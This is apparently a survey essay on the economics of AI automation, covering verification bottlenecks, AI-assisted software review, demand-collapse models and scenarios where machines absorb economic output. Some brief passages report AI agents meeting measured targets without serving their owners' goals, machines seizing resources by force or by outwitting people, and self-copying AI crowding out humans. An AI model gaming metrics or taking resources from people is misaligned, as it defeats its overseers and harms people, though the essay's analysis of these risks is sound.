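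A firm may have reason to replace people even at steps they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that all have to succeed. AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person then checks only the final result. If a person does a step in the middle, the chain breaks, and somebody has to check the AI's work twice, once before that step and once at the end.

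Suppose, for example, that AI gets the first and third of three steps right 95 percent of the time, but the second only 70 percent of the time. Each check takes a person ten minutes, and AI starts again whenever its work fails. Leaving the second step to AI would take about 14 minutes of checking on average, while a person could do it in five, so considered alone, that step should go to the person. But the first and third steps would then need separate checks, and the three steps together would take about 26 minutes of human time. If AI does all three, a single check covers them. AI gets all three right 63 percent of the time, so checking takes about 16 minutes on average, and the firm saves about ten minutes by giving AI the step it does badly.

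The example assumes that a long chain is as quick to check as a short one and that running the AI again costs nothing. Where both assumptions roughly hold, a small improvement in AI can make a much longer chain worthwhile. Several human steps may then disappear at once after a long period with little change.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on the tasks people give to Anthropic's models. AI tends to do consecutive steps, and among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those next to other steps it does. A language model supplied the order of steps for some of the data, but the pattern also appears in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. Neighboring steps may also resemble each other in ways the data don't capture, so chaining may not be the whole explanation.

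### Who checks the work?

Demirer and colleagues still have a person check the work at the end of each chain. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini and colleagues argue that this checking will become the scarce input. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more. The cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which are much harder to increase. If an expert needs two hours to check a report, she can approve four in a working day, whether the AI wrote each one in an hour or a second.

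They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on. People can judge all of these in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take more checking, and there may be fewer people able to do it. Firms that automate junior work stop training the experts they will need later, and today's experts help train their replacements by writing down what they know. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini says that when answers cost almost nothing, human work shifts to knowing what to ask and checking that the result is correct.

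A firm could avoid this bottleneck by not checking, but Catalini and colleagues argue that checking is what makes output worth having. An AI agent can meet every target its owner measures and still not do what she wanted. They call the result "counterfeit utility", because it uses resources and raises measured output without being of real use to anyone. They are arguing against the economist Pascual Restrepo, who concludes that "we won't be missed" from a model in which growth eventually needs only more computing power.

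Firms could also have AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. If 10 in every 1,000 products are faulty and a checker catches 90 percent of faults, 1 faulty product gets through. But if the checker can't detect half of the faults at all and catches 90 percent of the rest, between 5 and 6 get through. Human inspectors have shared blind spots too, so this is a reason to use different kinds of checks, not necessarily human ones.

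People may not need to check each step of work that has a clear measure of success. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent adjust the training of a small language model overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed in months of tuning it by hand. To get the most from these tools, he said, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck." He limits this advice to work with objective measures and thinks AI is worse at anything "softer".

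The reply from Catalini and colleagues also depends on who will use the output. Only people can ultimately judge whether a holiday or a school gave them what they wanted, but an automated steel mill can detect poor ore from a mining robot. A machine-only economy would have no human customers, so its products would need far less human checking. It could run smoothly for a long time while producing nothing that people want.

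### People as the limit in software and AI research

Software companies have already had to deal with machines that work faster than people can check. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for wider trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use did not change at the same time.

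Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this rise was due to AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Even this figure could be too high, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

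The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from about 39 percent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

So human review did become a limit, and the company handled much of the extra work by automating review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not go up, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But developers don't reverse every bad change, and some problems only appear when someone modifies the code years later. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the new software was.

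People were not the only limit on this company's output. After developers started using AI, they produced about 44 percent more in code collections created since 2022 but only about 12 percent more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so most firms would probably see smaller gains.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public code from 224 organizations involved in AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed over time. The typical rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once.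 The share of their pull requests that were reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Some of them submitted a lot of unreviewed code even before they had agents, so AI can't explain all the difference.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers a wider range of work. The agents' 46 percent success rate was for research tasks of two to four hours. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates that the rate rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

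By the arithmetic of weak links, research would go only 1.85 times as fast if agents finished 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The actual speedup could be lower, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and those may be easier than the rest. It could also be higher, because a researcher can work on something else while an agent is busy. According to Infobae, the average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

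These success rates don't measure whether people slow the agents down. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. At OpenAI, people also choose the research priorities and decide which systems to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that computing power could become a more important limit as others disappear. If it does, replacing the remaining people would not speed up research much.

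METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimated they could work up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Weak links would produce this kind of gap. If the tasks that originally took just over half of the time went 12 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast.

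But this comparison is rough. Staff compared their speed with AI to their speed without it, whereas METR compared recent progress with progress during a period when Anthropic already used some AI. METR also considered the staff estimates very weak evidence. The part of the work that didn't speed up might have been computing experiments rather than what people do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found no sign of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, though it had little confidence in its forecast for the next 12 months.

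But agents can fall short even when nobody is there to slow them down. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents working on their own were given the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. They also identified many of the weaknesses in their own papers, but added caveats instead of changing course. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. They knew that AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' failure to change course is hard to blame on a human bottleneck.

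## Who would buy the output if nobody earned wages?

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, it stops paying her wages and can still sell to the same customers. But she was a customer of other firms, and if they all replace their workers too, each of them loses buyers. In an economy where machines could do everything, firms might have nobody to sell to.

### The case for a collapse in demand

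Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, cites two technology writers who make this argument. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Martin Ford wrote that an economy built on mass-market production must eventually decline under full automation, because the people who buy its products depend on jobs for their income. Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* that automation could shut most people out of the economy, which would then shrink because those people couldn't afford what the technology could make.

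Imas illustrates the argument with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, where everybody eats fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend all their wages on food. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves, the workers all move to the coconut groves. Fish gets cheaper, so they may even be better off. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester, and the workers have no other work to move to. The machines could now supply 10,000 fish and coconuts, but the workers have no money and the owners want only 200. Most of the machines stand idle, and the owners have no reason to build more.

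Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. Companies have laid off office workers and spent part of the savings on better AI, which allowed more layoffs. The former employees spend less, so companies that sell to households lose revenue and buy more AI to cut costs.

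In an ordinary downturn, falling sales would lead firms to invest less, which would slow the spread of AI. In Citrini Research's scenario, the spread doesn't slow, because firms use AI to save money. One imagined company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. The layoffs also affect high earners most. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so in the scenario a 2 percent fall in office employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 percent.

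Citrini Research calls this a scenario, not a prediction, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that it gripped Wall Street for a week.

The memo uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that counts in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. A reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), points out that national accounts don't work this way. If output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with it. Even unsold goods count as investment, because they add to their producer's stocks. The $15 million that the imagined company saves goes to shareholders, to the tax authorities, or to customers through lower prices.

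So output can't boom without a matching rise in spending. But on the island, output falls because the owners don't produce what they can't sell. A fall in output is consistent with the accounting rule, and Imas built a model to find the conditions under which it would happen.

### A model in which output falls

Many economists expect a boom from AI because they look at what the economy could produce. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard result, making an input cheaper raises total output in proportion to what the economy spends on that input. If a sector's labor costs equal 10 percent of GDP, machines that do the same work for nothing would add about 10 percent to GDP. The theorem assumes the economy produces all it can, but in Imas's model, firms produce only what people want to buy.

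Workers in the model spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. Economists call these fractions marginal propensities to consume. When workers receive 60 percent of income, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. People also buy 38 units of goods regardless of their income. Whoever sells those 38 units spends 62 percent of the proceeds, or about 23.6 units, and whoever receives that spends 62 percent of it in turn. Adding up all the rounds gives total output:

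*Y* = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

Suppose AI then cuts the labor share to 5 percent and prices fall by 30 percent. The average propensity to consume drops to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. Lower prices lead people to buy more, but Imas assumes they are close to satiation, the point at which more of a good adds almost nothing to their wellbeing. The purchases that don't depend on income therefore rise only from 38 to 40:

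*Y* = 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output falls by almost half, even though the economy could now produce far more than before.

The result depends heavily on the 40. The same formula shows how far the labor share would have to fall before output dropped below 100, for different responses to lower prices:

| Purchases that don't depend on income | Output shrinks if the labor share is below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
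| 40 | 57% |
| 54 | 37% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | 0% |

If people spent the same amount of money on these purchases after prices fell by 30 percent, they would buy about 54 units, and output would fall only if the labor share dropped below 37 percent. If they bought more than 80 units, output would rise even if wages disappeared. With Imas's own figure of 40 units, a drop of three percentage points in the labor share is enough to reduce output. We therefore can't learn much from the model until we know how much more people would buy at lower prices.

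### Adding investment

This version of the model has no investment, as Imas acknowledges. When an owner saves 80 cents of a dollar, the money drops out of the economy. In practice she would lend it or buy shares with it, and a firm might use it to build a factory. If people wanted to save more than firms wanted to borrow, interest rates should fall until firms were willing to borrow the rest.

Imas therefore adds investment and a floor on interest rates. One reason for such a floor is that savers can hold cash, which pays nothing, instead of lending at a loss. In his example, output starts at 100, of which firms invest 15 and households buy the other 85. The capital stock is worth three years of output. With the same propensities to consume as before, 62 of the 85 depends on household income and 23 does not.

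If the labor share fell to 5 percent and output stayed at 100, households would buy only 23 + 23.5 = 46.5. Firms would have to invest the other 53.5, and Imas doubts that they would find enough profitable projects. With interest rates already at the floor, cheaper loans can't persuade them. If they keep investing 15 percent of whatever they sell, output settles at about the level Imas reports:

*Y* = 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

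Falling investment deepens the slump here, because firms that sell less stop replacing machines they don't need. The capital stock shrinks by about as much as output.

Imas still concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because too many things would have to go wrong together. Owners would have to run out of things to want, interest rates would have to get stuck, and both the central bank and the government would have to fail to respond. The economy would also be getting extremely rich, which makes most problems easier to solve. He discusses these reasons with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin in the Empiricrafting podcast episode *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*. Imas also expects people to keep some tasks for a long time, so the labor share would fall more slowly than in his example. But he thinks weak demand could still make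 AI-driven growth slower than many people forecast.

He finds it hard to believe that people would ever want nothing more. Earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and AI may create new things to want, such as treatments that extend life. People also care about status, so someone who has had enough ice cream may still pay a great deal for an item that nobody else can have. Fradkin adds that people might take on enormous projects, such as exploring the universe, even if they were already comfortable. Benzell isn't sure, and suggests that a rich person might settle into a perfect virtual world, surrounded by AI characters who admire her. Imas replies that people are built to seek the approval of other people.

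One commenter on Imas's essay pointed out that somebody has to make the automatic coconut harvester, and that person earns wages. This is a good objection to the parable as told, but it wouldn't apply if machines also made the machines. Automating gradually wouldn't preserve wages either once machines did everything. Demand would then depend on what the owners wanted and on whether firms still had something worth building.

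### When too little is saved

In Imas's model, owners save more than firms can use. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes an economy that shrinks for the opposite reason, too little saving. It makes two goods, called corn and prayers. Corn stands for anything machines can produce, and it takes capital and computer code. Prayers stand for personal services and take only human labor. People live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work when young and live on their savings when old, so the amount of machinery in the economy depends on how much young people save from their wages.

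At first, code lasts only one period, so programmers have to write it all again. Then a technical advance allows 70 percent of it to survive. Programmers earn more because their work keeps its value for longer, and national income rises by 7.8 percent. But as old code accumulates, firms need less new code. Programmers move into personal services, where they push down wages for everyone. In the long run, wages are 24.8 percent and national income 4.2 percent below where they started, although the economy has over 50 percent more code.

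The economy ends up with 65 percent less machinery, because people save less and put some of their savings into the rights to existing code. Machinery is made of corn in this model, and wages measured in corn fall by almost half. In round numbers, a generation that used to save 20 units of corn and put them all into machinery now saves about 11 and spends about 4 of those on rights to code, which leaves 7 for machinery. People who are young when the advance arrives are 14.2 percent better off over their lives, while those born much later are 16.5 percent worse off.

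These results assume that young people save 20 percent of their income. If they save 85 percent, national income ends up 16.8 percent higher instead, and later generations gain. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also finds that better robots are more likely to do harm when people save little. In some versions of its model, a small improvement in robots hurts later generations but a large one helps them.

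The shrinking in *Robots Are Us* depends on people saving out of their wages. Benzell and colleagues note that it wouldn't happen if people cared about their descendants as they do about themselves and so planned as if they would live forever. A shortage of machinery would raise interest rates, and people would respond by saving more. A company or investment fund that keeps reinvesting its profits has much the same effect, because the profits pay for new machines and nobody has to save for them out of a paycheck. An economy without wages would run short of machinery in this way only if the owners of the machines consumed too much of the profits.

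### Owners as buyers

When wages disappear, the income from what the economy sells goes to owners instead. Citadel Securities accepts that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend some of it, and they can reinvest the rest or governments can tax it. Demand could fall permanently only if machines replaced nearly all workers, governments did almost nothing about it, and firms ran out of worthwhile investments, all at the same time. Citadel Securities also notes that in 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour workweek. Productivity rose about as he expected, but people chose to consume much more instead of working much less.

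Owners already account for much of the growth in consumption. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that rising share prices caused about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. The estimate assumes that shareholders spend an extra 2.7 cents per dollar their shares gain. At that rate, a $3 trillion stock market fall would cut consumption by about $81 billion. Such spending can replace some of what workers buy, but it also makes demand depend on the mood of investors.

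Owners don't need to consume everything that workers used to buy, as long as their firms invest the rest. The less owners consume, the more the economy depends on investment. If they consumed nothing, all demand would come from firms buying machines.

### Machines to make machines

Around 1900, many socialists expected capitalism to break down because workers were too poor to buy what it produced. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, replied that total output could keep rising even if consumption fell. He based this on Karl Marx's tables showing how industries that make machines and industries that make consumer goods supply one another. If households bought less, firms could buy more machines and use them to make still more machines. Tugan-Baranovsky even imagined an economy in which a single remaining worker kept all the machinery running.

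A small invented example shows that the numbers can work. Suppose each machine lasts one year and in that time produces 1.5 units of output, which can be either machines or consumer goods:

| Year | Output | New machines | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 105 | 77 | 28 |
| 3 | 115.5 | 89.5 | 26 |
| 4 | 134 | 110 | 24 |
| 5 | 165 | 143 | 22 |

Consumption falls every year, yet output grows faster and faster, and firms buy every machine. Firms still have to build the right kinds of machines. If they made too many trucks and too few steel mills, trucks would go unsold even though total spending was high enough. Tugan-Baranovsky thought mismatches like this caused crises.

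Rosa Luxemburg attacked Tugan-Baranovsky's argument in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She thought it made no sense, even from a capitalist's point of view, to build machines only to build more machines. Somebody had to want the growing output, and she concluded that capitalism needed buyers outside itself, such as peasants and colonies. In the 1920s, Nikolai Bukharin rejected both her conclusion and Tugan-Baranovsky's view. He argued that industries form a chain that ends in consumer goods. Coal goes into steel, steel goes into looms, and looms make cloth. If people bought less and less cloth, demand for looms, steel and coal would eventually have to fall.

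Bukharin's objection assumes that the chain has an end. In von Neumann's later model, the chain can be a circle, and the economy can grow without a final consumer. Luxemburg's objection is harder to answer because it concerns motives. The owner of a mine doesn't need to know who will benefit in the end, as long as she expects a robot factory to pay for her ore. But the factory's owner buys the ore only because he expects to sell robots, perhaps to another mine. If households buy nothing, each owner's decisions depend on what they expect the other owners to do. Alexander similarly doubted that anyone would finance such a loop on purpose.

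### The AI building boom

The boom in data centers gives some idea of how large investment in machines can become. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure would equal about 14 percent of all private fixed investment in the United States, up from about 3 percent in 2022, though some of the money goes to projects in other countries.

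Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, expects the boom to last. According to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, he projects spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the country spent on its railroads or highways.

These companies are also spending a growing share of their earnings on equipment. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for the same five firms. Their capital spending equaled 38 percent of the cash their businesses brought in during 2020 and 69 percent in 2025. The companies' own forecasts imply 113 percent for 2026, so together they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Owners can evidently choose to put everything a business earns into machines, at least for a while.

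So far, the AI boom has added little to total demand in the United States. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but this had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to production in other countries. The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brought the total effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent.

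Some economists had credited AI investment with half or more of US growth in 2025. But the Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists now put its contribution at "basically zero", partly because of imports.

But these low figures don't show that investment is a poor substitute for household spending. When an American firm buys chips from Taiwan, the spending adds to Taiwan's output instead of America's, so it still supports demand in the world as a whole. Furman also points out that the boom came when the US economy was already near full employment. Extra demand then pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. Outside computers, communications equipment and data centers, private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. In a slump like the one in Imas's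 model, with machines idle, the same spending would probably raise output by more.

The boom is also far from an example of demand without wages. By Trammell's measure, about half the price of American computers and electronics still ends up as wages somewhere in the supply chain, which workers then spend.

Today's investors expect to sell to somebody eventually. The economist Jared Bernstein told Paul Krugman in *Bubbel Trubbel* (2026) that AI is probably a bubble, because the companies are spending far more than they can plausibly earn. According to his figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*, the industry has invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans about $6 trillion through 2030. Its revenue is just under $300 billion, and Bernstein thinks it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. Wachter and Wachter instead assume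 that the companies know what they are doing, and calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive for the spending planned through 2027 to pay off.

### Can saving pay for the machines?

Imas's economy gets stuck because owners save more than firms want to invest. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, shows how their saving could support an investment boom instead. In his model, workers spend all their wages, while owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. As firms install AI that can do workers' jobs, income shifts to the owners, who save more, and this eventually lowers the interest rate. In the long run the rate is

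*R* = *ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

where *W* is the owners' wealth, *ρ* measures how impatient they are to consume, and *θ* measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If *ρ* is 6 percent and *θW* is 1, for example, the interest rate is 3 percent. If the owners' wealth triples, the rate falls to 1.5 percent. Lower rates make more projects worth paying for and help to justify high share prices, which in turn encourage firms to build.

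In Caballero's model, firms also have profitable investments to make, because AI can supply the labor needed to run extra machines. The return on new capital therefore stays level as long as firms can keep putting more AI to work. Imas instead assumes that there are too few profitable projects to absorb what the owners save.

The boom can still fail. The model can have two stable outcomes, one with a lot of capital and one with little, and the economy's direction depends on investors' beliefs. If investors lose confidence partway through, share prices drop, investment collapses, and the economy goes back to having little capital, which is a modern form of Luxemburg's worry. Large government deficits, higher borrowing costs or equipment that quickly becomes obsolete could rule out the high-capital outcome. Caballero calls his paper "a possibility argument" and doesn't claim that today's share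 prices are right.

In his model, investment makes up for missing consumption only while capital is growing. Once it stops growing, firms buy just enough machines to replace the ones that wear out, and the owners consume all remaining profits. The economy then depends on human buyers again, although most of them may be rich. Tugan-Baranovsky's economy never reaches this point because its firms buy more machines every year.

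Both cases show that output need not fall when wages disappear, as long as owners consume enough or firms keep finding things to build. But 100 dollars of output could be mostly food, houses and medical care for the owners, or mostly mines and power plants that supply other mines and power plants. GDP would be the same either way, so we can't tell whom the economy serves just from knowing that all its output is sold.

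## Could machines be the ones the economy serves?

Economists count a family's bread as consumption and a power company's turbine as investment because they assume production is ultimately for people, and a turbine is worth having only if it helps supply them later. Korinek has built a model without this assumption, in which a machine can use output in the same sense that a person does.

### One rule for people and machines

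Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, imagines an observer from another galaxy who lands on Earth and finds people and machines busy with one another. People keep checking the little black boxes they carry, so it isn't obvious who controls whom. The observer would probably conclude that two kinds of moderately intelligent entities live here and depend on each other.

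In Korinek's model, people and machines both supply work and absorb output. They use that output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and their numbers grow or shrink depending on how much they absorb. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, but "the basic economic function is the same."

Everything the economy makes goes to one kind or the other:

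*X*(*h*) + *X*(*m*) = *F*(*A*(*h*)*L*(*h*), *A*(*m*)*L*(*m*), *T*)

*X*(*h*) is the output that people absorb, and *X*(*m*) is what machines absorb. On the right, each *L* is an amount of work and each *A* is how productive that work is. *T* is an input that nobody can make more of, such as land. Economists call this a market-clearing equation because it sets the amount users take up equal to the amount the economy produces. It can balance with *X*(*h*) at zero, as long as machines produce enough to maintain themselves.

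Machines don't have to be conscious to absorb resources. Korinek's example is a computer virus, which takes up computing power and copies itself without feeling or wanting anything. Economists usually describe a buyer by her preferences, but Korinek describes a machine by a rule that links the resources it absorbs to how fast machines of its kind multiply. He treats the two descriptions as mathematically equivalent.

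### Sharing the land

Suppose machines do all the work and people are idle. Each machine and each person needs one unit of output a year. There are 100 units of land, and output is two times the square root of the number of machines times the amount of land.

| Machines | Output | Machines' upkeep | People the rest can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | 75 |
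| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, uses the term "absorption frontier" for the combinations of people and machines that an economy can sustain. Up to 100 machines, adding machines lets the land support more people. Beyond that, each new machine adds less to output than it needs for its own upkeep, so there is less for people. With 400 machines, nothing is left for people, yet the economy still reproduces itself every year. Korinek uses this extreme case to reject the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand.

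In a market economy, the outcome depends on who owns the land. When there are 100 machines, one more would add one unit of output. If machines earn what they add, they receive 100 units, just enough for their upkeep, and the other 100 go to people as land rent. Korinek notes that we could say either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke".

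With 400 machines, one more would add only half a unit. The machines earn 200 units from their work but need 400, so they can survive only if they also receive all the land rent. The machines, or funds that spend on their behalf, would therefore have to own the land. Korinek also mentions that machines could get resources outside the market, by brute force or by outwitting people.

The output of better machines could go to people or to more machines. If machines became four times as productive, the same land could support 400 people alongside 400 machines, or 1,600 machines and no people. When people also work and land earns half of all income, as it does here, a machine has to produce more than twice as much per unit of upkeep as a person before machines let the land support more people.

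Korinek finds that if machines keep improving forever, both the value of human work and the number of people fall toward zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the land rent. They also survive if machines have no use for the land and other fixed inputs that go into human goods, or if machines need something that can't be made without people's help.

People could lose their place in the economy as horses did. Korinek (2019) points out in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* that horses lived in symbiosis with people for centuries, until tractors made them useless on farms. But people, unlike horses, own the land where their food grows.

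Machines can also absorb output without the economy serving them. With 100 machines, half of all output goes to their upkeep, but the economy still serves people, just as a farmer who feeds 100 horses to grow her own food is farming for herself. But at 400 machines, no person benefits from the upkeep.

### Growth as the purpose

Luxemburg asked who would want the output of an economy that builds machines only to build more machines. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2026) answers that AI companies could want it in order to grow.

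According to the post, a seller needs a buyer who offers something useful in return. Lions would eat any food people gave them, but nobody gains by supplying them because they give little back. An AI company could be as useful a customer as a person, by using electricity and doing jobs for other companies. One that owned land could make and sell goods, then spend the proceeds on more land.

cousin_it imagines a world of such companies pushing against one another by economic and military means. Small groups of people might lead some of them, but competition would force these to behave like the rest. Everyone else would live like the small native animals in the video game Factorio, which scurry around next to huge automated factories. If one of them offered a bundle of twigs for the local water supply, the factory owner would refuse, because the water makes goods worth far more than twigs.

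One commenter usually answers the question of demand by saying that robots will build yachts for billionaires. Another replied that robots could build yachts for other robots, and that people would have nowhere to live if the natural environment were gone.

This answers Luxemburg, because a mining company that wants to expand has a reason to buy robots even if households buy nothing. cousin_it considers such a world our most likely future, but shows only that we can imagine it, and doesn't explain why companies devoted to growth would come to dominate an economy that people started for their own purposes.

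### Selection for those who reinvest

Such an economy could arise without anyone choosing it. In his June 2026 conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel pointed out that evolution gave people the drives that now determine what the world economy produces. He expects a similar process among AI systems, or firms that use them, in which the fastest-growing ones end up with the most resources. Those probably won't be the ones that spend heavily on human-intrinsic goods.

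Suppose a group with 1 percent of all wealth earns 10 percent a year and reinvests all of it. Everyone else also earns 10 percent but consumes half of it, so their wealth grows 5 percent a year. After about 99 years, the group owns half of all wealth, and after another 99 it owns 99 percent. The group doesn't need to be better at investing or take anything from anyone.

Some people already behave a little like this. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits but prefers to build more data centers. Trammell suggested several reasons why someone might always want more wealth. People may compete for political or religious influence, for example, and some utilitarians would like to use vast resources to create as many happy beings as possible. These are still human purposes, so if such people dominated the economy, it could be full of machines working for other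 machines and still serve the wishes of a few owners.

Imas objected that people rarely accumulate wealth for its own sake, and that the great industrialists of the past bought things and built libraries. Trammell answered that some people have had unusual wishes, such as filling the universe with monuments to themselves. He said "dissipation shocks", in which heirs squander a fortune or a foundation spends it, have kept such people from taking over the economy. Patel added that before index funds, heirs had no easy way to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy, because a few companies created most of the value and were easy to miss.

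These shocks can cancel the gains from faster growth. In the example above, the small group's wealth relative to everyone else's grows about fourfold in 30 years. If its members then give away or lose three quarters of their wealth, that gain disappears. If this happens every generation, the group makes no lasting gain.

A trust or an AI system might avoid such losses, because it doesn't have to die or leave its wealth to children. Korinek lists greater patience among the reasons machines could accumulate resources. He also describes corporations as entities that build up wealth while their shareholders have limited control. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), he writes that governments, corporations and markets have already developed "interests of their own". But an entity that can live indefinitely won't necessarily keep growing, because companies can go bankrupt and shareholders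 can sometimes force them to pay out profits.

The return on saving may not stay high either. Imas expects it to fall if people have had enough of what machines can make, which would lead the rich to consume more. Trammell gave an example in which one robot can turn into 100 within a year. If the price of a robot falls by 99 percent relative to a ballet ticket over that year, a robot owner who likes ballet gains nothing by waiting to buy tickets. An owner who just wants robots still ends up with 100 times as many. She could come to own nearly all the machines, though they might not be worth many ballet tickets.

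Selection could also act on AI systems directly. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers systems that design their own successors, so that later systems inherit whatever helped earlier ones spread. *The Selfish Machine* argues, however, that intelligent planners can do the selecting and may prefer docile, obedient AI, as farmers bred tame animals, so even ruthless competition between firms might not favor selfish AI. It accepts that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

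### Machines that make too many copies

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people still choose which machines to buy and run but can't see exactly how each machine will behave. Firms supply the machines with a limited amount of electricity. Each machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines, and the rest becomes consumer goods. The software also copies itself onto every new machine. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine.

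We can use the numbers from the land example, with 100 units of electricity instead of land. The best outcome for people is to have 100 machines. In each round, every machine uses one unit of electricity to make one consumer good and one new machine, which replaces it. Suppose a copying error makes a few machines each produce 1.01 machines and 0.99 consumer goods. Their numbers grow by 1 percent a round and double after 70 rounds, while the other machines only replace themselves.

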